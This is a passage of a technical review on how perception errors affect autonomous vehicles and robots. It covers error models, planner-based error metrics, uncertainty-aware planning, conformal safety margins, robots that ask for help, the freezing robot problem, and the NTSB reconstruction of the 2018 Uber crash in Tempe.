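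In simulation, errors typical of the camera-only setup brought the car within a metre of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6% of runs. When a pedestrian also stepped into the road, the car came that close in 59.0% of runs, compared with 99.2% for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. The vehicle ahead had already slowed the car, so it had more time to react.

This model goes through the real objects one by one, so it can hide or displace them but cannot add false ones. Nascimento and colleagues note that other error models have the same gap, so simulations using them cannot reveal phantom braking. Error models are also difficult to validate. Piazzoni and colleagues consider one valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system, and checking that takes physical tests. Comparing the modelled errors with the real ones is easier but gives weaker evidence that the model is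 valid.

Error models also allow some conclusions to be proved mathematically. Yan and colleagues treat misses as random switches between seeing and not seeing the vehicle ahead, and add random noise to each measurement. If $x$ is the car's deviation from the state it should be in, such as the correct following distance and speed, they derive a condition under which

$$\mathbb{E}[x^T x] \le M \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

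This means that the average squared deviation eventually stays below some fixed limit $M$. The condition can hold even if the deviation grows while the vehicle ahead is undetected, as long as detection resumes soon enough. Yan and colleagues used this result to design a cruise controller that tolerates missed detections. But the guarantee covers only an average, so it does not exclude a collision during one unusually long gap in detection. It also assumes simplified, linear equations of motion and does not cover phantoms.

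### The same failure rate on different roads

The harm done by a given error rate depends on where the errors happen. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, modelled a drive as random movement among eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is on open road or at an intersection, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They took the rates at which cars move between states from recordings of human drivers. They then assumed that perception missed one hazard in 1,000 in a single type of situation and was perfect in the rest.

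At high speed, this failure rate caused more serious accidents on open road than at intersections. At low speed, where the model allows only minor accidents, it did more harm at intersections. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving on open road.

Their result does not show that a single miss is more dangerous there, because the difference may come mostly from how often hazards arise. In the recordings, cars went from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times on open road and only twice within an intersection. The absolute accident rates are also uncertain, because this part of the model assumes the car always notices an overlooked hazard a moment later and never crashes before then.

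### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Standard detector scores ignore context altogether. They penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring detectors by how much their errors change a car's plan. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will go over roughly the next four seconds, given a map and the objects nearby. They ran it once with the real objects and once with the objects a detector reported, and added up the differences between the two predictions:

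$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{real objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network assigns to each position $x$ at time $\Delta$ from now. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two predictions agree. It grows as the second prediction assigns less probability to positions that are likely under the first.

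Philion and colleagues then deleted objects from recorded scenes one at a time, and placed a one-metre phantom at each point of a grid. Phantoms changed the plan most when they lay on the car's likely path. The nearest objects were not always the ones whose deletion changed the plan most. In an online survey, respondents judged which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and 79% of the 730 answers agreed with the new score rather than a standard one. The survey used only cases where the two scores disagreed, and some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task.

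A similar test can run while the car is driving. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert hypothetical objects to find where an unseen object would change the planner's action, then examine those parts of the camera image at high resolution. They also re-examine the detected objects on which the current action depends, because adding objects cannot expose a phantom that already makes the car brake as hard as it can. The method used about a quarter of the pixels and, in about 98% of frames, led to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution. It can do no better than the high-resolution detector, so it cannot find objects that detector misses.

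A large change in the plan does not always mean great harm. A car might make a wide but safe detour around a phantom cone, or it might swerve slightly and hit a real one. Li and Yang therefore measure how an error changes the planner's comparison of its options. In their example from the previous section, hitting a cone has a penalty of 10 and braking hard has a penalty of 5. Suppose the cone is really at the side of the road but perception puts it in the car's path. In truth, driving on is better than braking by 5. According to perception, it is worse by 5, so the error has shifted the comparison by 10. In general, if $a^*$ is the action that is truly best and $a$ is an alternative, the shift is

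$$\Delta(a) = \big[U_q(a^*) - U_q(a)\big] - \big[U_p(a^*) - U_p(a)\big]$$

where $U_p$ is the expected utility given the real situation and $U_q$ the expected utility given what perception reports. In the cone example, this is −5 − 5 = −10. The score is the most negative value over all the alternatives.

The two methods can rank the same errors differently. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 metres per second that needed about 30 metres to stop. The score from Philion and colleagues rated a missed obstacle as worse the closer it was. Li and Yang's measure rated a miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car would have hit a nearer obstacle even after detecting it. That ranking makes sense only if impact speed matters little, since detecting the obstacle at 20 metres would still have cut the impact speed from 14 to about 9 metres per second.

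Both measures can show when better detection no longer improves driving. Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds. Its standard score tended to keep rising, but neither planner-based measure improved much after the seventh round. The weakness of both measures is that they depend on the planner. If a planner wrongly ignores cyclists, a missed cyclist will seem harmless.

### Speed lost to phantoms and braking demanded by misses

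The effort metrics that Kaul and colleagues published in March 2026 avoid this dependence by using only the laws of motion. Suppose an object is $R$ metres ahead, the car is closing on it at $\Delta v$ metres per second, and the car takes $t$ seconds to react (they use 0.3). To match the object's speed before reaching it, the car must brake at

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v \, t)}$$

Kaul and colleagues calculate this value for a phantom in every frame, average it over the frames that require braking, and multiply the average by the number of seconds the phantom lasts. The result, called false speed reduction, is in metres per second. In one scene, a phantom that required mild braking of 1.46 metres per second squared lasted 12 seconds and scored 17.5. Another required braking of 6.4 metres per second squared but scored 9.5 because it lasted only 1.5 seconds.

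For a missed object, they take the highest braking demand in any frame of the miss, capped at 10 metres per second squared, and call it the maximum deceleration rate. Their full version also allows for the object's own acceleration, but the formula above is enough for a stationary one. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second fails to detect a stopped vehicle. At 40 metres, braking at 3.2 metres per second squared would be enough. If the miss lasts until the vehicle is 20 metres away, the car needs 7.3, which is an emergency stop.

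Kaul and colleagues applied both metrics to three perception systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recorded driving. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. On nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed objects would have required braking of less than 2 metres per second squared, and 76% to 93% of phantoms would have slowed the vehicle by less than 1 metre per second. Counting errors can therefore mislead. CenterPoint produced more phantom cars on nuScenes than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused a third less total speed loss because they were less persistent.

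The share of harmless phantoms might differ in a deployed car, because all three systems kept any detection with a score above 0.1 and a real car might discard many of these. Many of the errors rated critical were probably harmless too, because the method ignores lanes. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

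The speed losses also can't be taken literally. The worst phantom had a calculated loss of 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h. The car in the recording never reacted to the phantom, so the calculation kept counting required braking long after a real car would have slowed down or stopped.

### Whether the car recovers

That problem affects all open-loop tests, in which software processes a recording and cannot influence what happens next. On the road, a car that detects an obstacle late may still steer around it, and a car that brakes for a phantom may speed up again once the phantom disappears. Closed-loop tests can capture such recoveries because the software's actions change the simulated scene.

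Open-loop and closed-loop tests often give different results. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a competition in which most planners scored well on recordings, but scores dropped significantly when the planners had to drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems that had published results on both kinds of benchmark. The overall open-loop score ranked them in nearly the same order as the closed-loop score, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.45 for the collision part of the open-loop score. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only eight systems. *iPad* (2025) compared versions of one driving system saved during training and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse, possibly because the recorded traffic could not react to them. None of these studies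 inserted perception errors, but they give reason to doubt that an open-loop measure of danger predicts collisions.

Closed-loop tests can also mislead if the other vehicles just repeat their recorded movements. *AETHER* (2026) ran four planners in such traffic, and 39% to 47% of the drives ended in a collision. In most of these, the test car had left its original path and a recorded vehicle ran into it, usually from behind. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched drives, while collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly.

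How surrounding traffic reacts matters especially in tests with phantom objects, because the main danger of a needless stop is a rear-end collision. A test exaggerates that danger if the other vehicles never react, and would hide it if they always braked in time. No one has yet tested whether the reactive vehicles in *AETHER* behave like real drivers.

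## Experiments with planners that take uncertainty into account

The planners in the previous section treated every object on the list as real and everything else as empty road. Uncertainty-aware planners also use the probability that each belief is true. Planning with a full partially observable Markov decision process is usually too slow, so engineers use simpler methods that each handle one kind of uncertainty.

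### Braking a little for a doubtful object

In cities, autonomous vehicles often track objects that may not be real. *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (2020) describes recordings from an experimental car in the centre of Ulm, Germany. Of 13,065 hand-labelled samples of tracked objects, 4,763 were phantoms, and glass façades were a major cause. The usual remedy is to discard objects whose existence probability (the estimated chance that an object is real) falls below a threshold, but the planner then treats all the remaining objects alike.

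Taş and Stiller pass the probability on to the planner instead. Suppose a stationary car may be blocking the lane ahead, with an existence probability of 20%. The planner works out two manoeuvres together, one that ignores the car and one that stops for it. The two must be identical for the short stretch that the vehicle will drive before it plans again, but can differ after that. The planner minimises

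$$J = w_A J_A + w_B J_B$$

where $J_A$ is the cost of the manoeuvre that ignores the car and $J_B$ the cost of the one that stops. The weights are roughly 80% and 20%, adjusted for the detector's error rates. Suppose stopping calls for braking at 3 metres per second squared, ignoring the car calls for none, and each cost grows with the square of the departure from its ideal. The vehicle then brakes at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. If the next readings raise the probability to 80%, it brakes at 2.4.

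The probability that the object exists affects only comfort, because the planner always requires that full braking after the shared stretch would still stop the vehicle short of the object. At 15 metres per second, with full braking at 8 metres per second squared and a new plan every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs about 17 metres to stop. A phantom that appears closer than this still causes an emergency stop, however low its estimated probability. Taş and Stiller derive the method but do not test it on the road or in simulation.

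### Limiting the probability of a collision

A chance constraint forbids any plan whose probability of collision exceeds a set limit. In the version that Shah and colleagues built, the prediction software gives a most likely position $\mu$ for each nearby vehicle at each future moment, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how far off that position may be. It does this separately for each manoeuvre the other vehicle might make. The planner then finds the ellipse of positions $y$ that contains the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability:

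$$(y-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) \le \beta$$

For a probability of 95%, $\beta$ is 5.99. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of $\sqrt{5.99}$, or about 2.45, standard deviations. The planner enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the centre of its own car outside it. Of the plans that do this, it picks the smoothest one that stays close to the intended route.

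Suppose one car is about to overtake another, and both are 2 metres wide. If the standard deviation of the other car's position is 0.5 metres, their centres must stay 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 metres apart, which is possible in lanes 3.5 metres wide. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the centres must stay 4.45 metres apart, and the car cannot overtake. The stated uncertainty therefore determines what the car may do, whether or not that uncertainty is accurate.

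The 95% applies to each vehicle at each moment separately, not to the whole drive, so the risk can add up over a plan. However, the ellipse is stricter than the limit suggests. In the overtaking example, the cars collide only if the other car is at least 2.45 standard deviations closer than estimated, which has a probability of 0.7%, not 5%.

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) compares three planners in 100 randomised simulations. A planner that treated predictions as exact collided in 36% of them. A chance-constrained planner collided in 10%, but 14.2% of the time it found no plan that satisfied its constraints. The third planner computes a safe region whose size depends on the current uncertainty about other road users' intentions, their future paths and the vehicle's own position. It never collided and always found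 a plan, although zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Leaving out any one of the three uncertainties removed its protection against collisions.

### Planning for what may be hidden

When a parked van completely hides a cyclist, the perception system has no object to which it could assign a probability. Taş and Stiller's planner therefore places a hypothetical vehicle at the edge of what the car can see and assumes that this vehicle may ignore the traffic rules. The car approaches slowly enough to stop before their paths cross. If a real vehicle comes into view and slows down enough to show that it is giving way, the planner lifts the speed restriction.

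This limits the vehicle's speed according to the distance to the nearest point where someone could emerge, which may be only a few metres on a street lined with parked cars. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the braking formula in the previous section allows 43 km/h when that distance is 20 metres and 28 km/h when it is 10 metres.

A planner that prepares for the worst case needs no statistics, but it slows the car at every parked van. Some planners that Taş and Stiller review instead sample possible hidden road users and estimate the risk they pose, which allows smoother driving. But these planners need an estimate of the probability that a person is behind the van. If that estimate is too low, the car will drive too fast past the few vans that do hide someone.

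### Setting a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction can also produce a safety margin, whatever the distribution of the errors. Suppose a robot's detector draws boxes around furniture and the robot steers around the boxes. An engineer collects 99 calibration scenes in which the true positions of the furniture are known. For each scene, the engineer works out how much the boxes would have to grow on every side to cover all the furniture. That distance is the scene's error score. For a 10% error rate, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

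$$\lceil (99+1)(1-0.10) \rceil = 90$$

If the 90th smallest score is 40 centimetres, the robot adds 40 centimetres to every side of every box from then on.

This works because a new scene's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if the scene comes from the same source as the other 99. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case 40 centimetres is enough. A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one but needs a larger margin.

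The formula also shows how much data a strict error rate requires. With 99 scenes, a 1% error rate uses the largest score. A 0.5% rate would need the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin can guarantee that rate. An error rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 scenes.

Conformal prediction guarantees an average failure rate. The margin may fail in 2% of tidy rooms and 40% of cluttered ones and still meet a 10% failure target overall. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so with one particular set of 99 scenes, the true success rate usually lies between 83% and 95%. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) allowed for this variation by choosing a stricter rank, which made them 99% confident of meeting their target with the 400 scenes they had.

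The guarantee fails if the new conditions differ from those of the calibration scenes, for instance if a robot calibrated in offices is used in a warehouse. The planner can also cause such a change, because a wider margin sends the robot along different paths. It then sees the furniture from new angles, and its detector makes different errors. Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each room by the detector's largest error across 2,000 sampled robot configurations, so that the resulting margin holds whichever path the robot takes.

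In tests of the method, a four-legged robot had to cross a room 8 metres square, with four to eight chairs in 30 different arrangements. The target was to stay safe in 85% of rooms, which required a margin of 73 centimetres, and the robot stayed safe in 90%. The comparison method, which averaged errors over positions, gave a margin of only 2 centimetres. With that margin the robot mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

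The paths were about as long with the 73-centimetre margin as with the small one, even though a margin that large could easily block a room. As the robot moves, it treats a spot as occupied only if the spot is inside the enlarged boxes in every view so far. This is legitimate because the guarantee covers all views of a room at once. The robot also treats hidden areas as blocked until it can see that they are free.

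In simulation, Dixit and colleagues made the planner weight the remaining distance to the goal ten times as heavily. With the averaging method, the share of rooms in which the robot mistook occupied space for free space rose from 54% to 64%, although collisions happened to fall from 14% to 2%. With the worst-case method, the share rose only from 0% to 2%, and there were no collisions. This method assumes that obstacles stay still, so it does not yet cover traffic.

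### Robots that ask for help

A robot that is uncertain can also ask a person for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when it should ask. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Every option above a cut-off, which is calculated from 400 earlier examples, goes into a set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

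In a task with several steps, one mistake can change the situation at every later step. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences of steps, and scored each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

The researchers compared their method with a simpler rule, which adds options to a set until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. They tuned that rule to make the right plan about as often as their method, so they could compare how often the robot needed help. One robot arm sorted toy food on a table, and a wheeled robot with an arm worked in an office kitchen.

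| Robot | Method | Tasks completed | Steps at which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top arm | Conformal prediction | 74% | 58% |
| Table-top arm | Simpler rule | 72% | 72% |
| Table-top arm | No help | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot | Conformal prediction | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot | Simpler rule | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen robot | No help | 51% | 0% |

The arm asked for help at least once in 92% of its trials, so it was far from autonomous, though Ren and colleagues had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. They also replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were worse because it favoured the last options on the list regardless of their content. The kitchen plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot would have had to ask for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

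The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the text describing the scene is correct, that the robot can carry out the plan and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot's plans were right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. If its detector had missed the metal bowl, nothing in the language model's input would have indicated any ambiguity.

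### Confidence in vision-language-action models

Many newer robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. These robots have no separate planner that could use a probability. For them, researchers usually define confidence as the estimated probability that the current attempt will succeed.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four of these models in simulation. The models express a movement as a series of tokens (in some models, one for each direction of motion and one for the gripper) and assign a probability to each possible token. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot first moved, and compared this average with how often the robot succeeded. The two can differ because the token probabilities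 concern only the next movement, and a model may assign high probabilities to the tokens that move the robot towards the wrong cup.

Averaging the confidence over several rewordings of the instruction consistently reduced the calibration error, while the robot still followed the original instruction. The confidence was also too high for some parts of a movement and too low for others. Nearly every demonstration in the training data shows the gripper opening or closing, for example, but few show the wrist rotating. The second remedy therefore rescales the confidence for each part separately. Neither remedy changes what the robot does, so they can prevent a failure only if a person or another program acts on the corrected confidence.

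*CalVLA* (2026) trains the model itself to give higher probabilities to its actions in successful attempts than in failed ones, comparing attempts at the same task after a similar share of the time has passed. This training can change how well the robot performs, so the study also measures task success. Ranking attempts correctly does not guarantee calibration. A model that gave 90% to every success and 80% to every failure would rank them perfectly, but its failures would still look likely to succeed.

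Other models generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities at all. For these, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, measured how familiar a situation is from the model's internal features. They gave every moment in a set of successful demonstrations a random list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and trained a small network to predict the lists. Since the lists are random, the best prediction $q$ for a situation that occurs $n$ times is the average of its $n$ lists, and on average

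$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert q \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

A situation seen once scores 1, and one seen 100 times scores about 0.01. The network also receives the time step, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but may indicate a problem after the robot should have lifted something. Huang and colleagues then used a few labelled successes and failures to convert the scores into probabilities of success.

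They also describe two earlier approaches to failure detection. SAFE learns from labelled successes and failures across many tasks, so a robot must first fail in many different ways. The methods compared in FAIL-Detect learn only from successes, but they can easily mistake a harmless new scene for a failure when the robot does many kinds of work.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the new method estimated success more accurately than the alternatives. Handing over to an expert when confidence was low also led to more successes than never handing over. But a competent expert would probably raise the success rate even when called at random, so this comparison alone does not show that the robot called for help at the right moments. The method also assumes that familiar situations tend to end well, but a robot can drop a cup even in a familiar position.

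### The freezing robot

The main objection to planning that takes uncertainty into account is that it can make a machine too cautious to be useful. In 2010, the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the extreme case, the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, 2024).

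This can happen with chance constraints. Suppose two pedestrians are walking 2 metres apart, and the planner predicts each one's position a few seconds ahead with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. The region that contains each pedestrian with 95% probability has a radius of 1.2 metres, so the two regions overlap and close the gap, even before the planner allows for the robot's width. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

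*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that uncertainty about each person's path has little to do with why robots freeze. Even if a robot predicted every path perfectly, a dense crowd might have no gap wide enough for it to pass through. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed cannot take this into account.

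In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this argument by sending a robot 6 metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They recorded 488 runs over about three months. Their cooperative planner evaluates combinations of paths for the robot and the people, gives a low probability to those in which anyone comes too close, and follows the robot's path in the most likely combination. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was managing to avoid the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

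The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of its 108 runs. A planner with the same kind of predictions for each person, but without cooperation, was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. Its caution led to unsafe runs because it often found no safe way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. A simpler planner that only slowed down or stopped was never unsafe, but it made no progress at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator always stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced how people behaved around it.

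Instead of a belief about where people will go, a cooperative planner relies on a belief that they will make room, which can also be false. A small child or someone reading a phone may not step aside. In the cafeteria, even the cooperative planner consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, when people were standing almost shoulder to shoulder.

*Frozone* (2020) predicts where a robot is likely to freeze and steers it away from that area. This reduced freezing but could not eliminate it without people's cooperation. In *L2B* (2020), the robot addresses pedestrians to get them to clear a path.

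Sun and colleagues argue that the problem also occurs outside crowds, and that an automated vehicle creeping across a junction shows a milder form of it. In their simulated example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot assumes that the pedestrian will not adjust, it steps aside needlessly. If it assumes that the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in the open, it plans to dash through a gap that hardly exists. When the robot instead re-estimates at each step how willing the pedestrian is to make room, both can pass at the same time, though this is a single illustrative case.

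### Better probabilities or just more braking

The measured gains come from both more cautious driving and better probabilities, and few of these experiments separate the two. A car that brakes more will usually hit fewer things ahead of it, however bad its probabilities are. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing the reward for making progress cut collisions from 10 to 2 on 36 simulated routes, but completed routes also fell from 22 to 15. Collisions per kilometre fell by three quarters as well, so using that rate does not correct for the effect of caution. In a separate test unrelated to caution, removing a check for overlap between the car's outline and obstacles raised collisions from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by no more than 0.2%.

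A fair test therefore holds progress, or the amount of help, roughly constant. The experiments by Ren and colleagues come close to this, because their robots completed about as many tasks as with the simpler rule but asked for help less often. Both methods used the same probabilities from the language model, so the gain came from a better cut-off. In the experiments by Dixit and colleagues, the robot became safer by being more cautious. It kept a much larger distance from chairs, based on past errors, without taking longer paths. The added caution did limit progress when calibration data were scarce. In one simulated comparison, using 100 scenes for calibration instead of 200 raised the margin from 64 to 93 centimetres, and the robot reached its goal in 76% of rooms instead of 94%.

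Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for driving. They tested the same chance-constrained planner with three sources of predictions, in simulated traffic that reacted to the car. Two of the sources, HAICU and Trajectron++, are nearly identical neural networks, but HAICU also uses the probability that each road user is a pedestrian, a car or something else. The third assumes that everyone keeps moving at their present velocity.

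| Look-ahead | Predictions | Progress, as a share of an expert driver's | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Trajectron++ | 0.85 | 0.89 s | 0.64 |
| 3 seconds | HAICU | 0.73 | 1.44 s | 0.72 |
| 3 seconds | Constant velocity | 0.78 | 0.71 s | 0.70 |
| 8 seconds | Trajectron++ | 0.43 | 1.19 s | 0.55 |
| 8 seconds | HAICU | 0.68 | 2.52 s | 0.79 |
| 8 seconds | Constant velocity | 0.77 | 1.69 s | 0.72 |

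At 3 seconds, the car using HAICU had a longer time to collision than the car using Trajectron++ but made less progress, as extra caution would produce. At 8 seconds, it did better on both measures, which more braking cannot explain. The difference in overall score at 8 seconds is too large to be chance, but the times to collision are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 0.75 seconds.

It is less clear that HAICU did better because it accounted for uncertainty about object types. The driving benchmark does not supply probabilities for object types, so HAICU could not use them during the test. Its calibration error on the benchmark was also no smaller than that of Trajectron++. Its advantage was giving higher probability to the paths that vehicles took, which Shah and colleagues found mattered more for driving than the accuracy of its single best prediction.

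They also scaled the variances of HAICU's predictions up and down without changing the predicted positions. Cutting the variances to a third raised progress from 0.60 to 0.68 and the overall score from 0.73 to 0.77, but reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds. This suggests that the original variances were too large, though the change in score is within the margin of error. Tripling the variances lowered the score to 0.64 and, despite the extra caution, reduced the time to collision to 1.83 seconds.

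Some planners avoid a danger by going around it. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the probability of collision for many possible paths. In one recorded decision, that probability reached 0.83 next to a pedestrian, and the planner took a path through a lower-risk area. The study also examined 315 moments when a policy trained to imitate driving proposed a manoeuvre with a predicted collision probability above 50%. The planner usually chose a different manoeuvre, and in 92% of these moments no collision occurred in the next three seconds. Some of the rejected manoeuvres would have been harmless anyway, so the planner prevented fewer collisions than that figure suggests.

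A planner can benefit from better perception without using probabilities. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received only the detections above a fixed score. One completed more simulated drives with each of three improved detectors, mainly because it had fewer collisions. Given the true objects in view, it succeeded in 89.7% of drives, while the other succeeded in only 56.8%. Accounting for perceptual uncertainty could not have prevented the remaining failures, because those drives had no detection errors.

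## Two reconstructed crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

Investigators have reconstructed two crashes in enough detail to show, to a fraction of a second, what each car's software believed and how the car acted on it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Each car had detected the woman more than five seconds before hitting her, so neither crash happened simply because the software missed an object.

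### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Just before ten in the evening, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 70 km/h on a dry, lit road. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

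Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and likely goal. The goal depended on the object's class. For example, the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the earlier tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects of unknown type, labelled "other", and treated them as stationary.

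| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it expected her to do | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stand still | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stand still | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Move along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stand still or move along the next lane | Kept its speed |
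| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stand still | Kept its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Move along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Other | Stand still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be directly in the car's path | Suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Be directly in the car's path | Sounded a warning and planned a gentle slowdown |

The system kept detecting her until the crash and reported no sensor failure, but it was wrong about what she was and where she was going. After each change of label, the software had only one position for her, which was not enough to calculate a velocity, so it assumed that she was not moving. When a label lasted long enough to give her a short history of positions, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, and the car travelled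 more than 80 metres between first detecting her and recognising an emergency.

The right label might not have been enough, because Uber's software could not give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. If it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, though, it might have predicted the crossing from her speed. Keeping her history would probably have helped even with the wrong label, because the successive positions of a "vehicle" moving sideways at walking pace still show that it is about to enter the car's lane.

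### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no warning that it had begun.

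Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not link these collisions to needless braking.

By the time the second had passed, braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to brake hard, at up to 7 metres per second squared, only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

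The car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began, based on its recorded speeds. Police tests on that road imply that it needed about 21 metres to stop at full braking force, so only immediate, full-force braking could have stopped it before it reached her path. Had it begun braking then, within Uber's limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up, it would have hit her at about 50 to 55 km/h. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up rate to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 to 40 km/h. These rough calculations suggest that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved fairly little.

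Uber's car kept driving while its software predicted a bicycle directly ahead, although driving on would normally imply near-certainty that the road was clear. The suppression rule delayed the car's response however strong the evidence was. Its designers had decided in advance to accept this delay, during which the car travelled 19 metres, to reduce reactions to false detections.

The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. In a separate track test by Thatcham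 Research in Britain, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

### The operator

Suppressing the brakes made sense only if the operator was watching the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

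The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to guard against complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

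People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The software therefore depended on the operator to act but received no information about whether she was ready.

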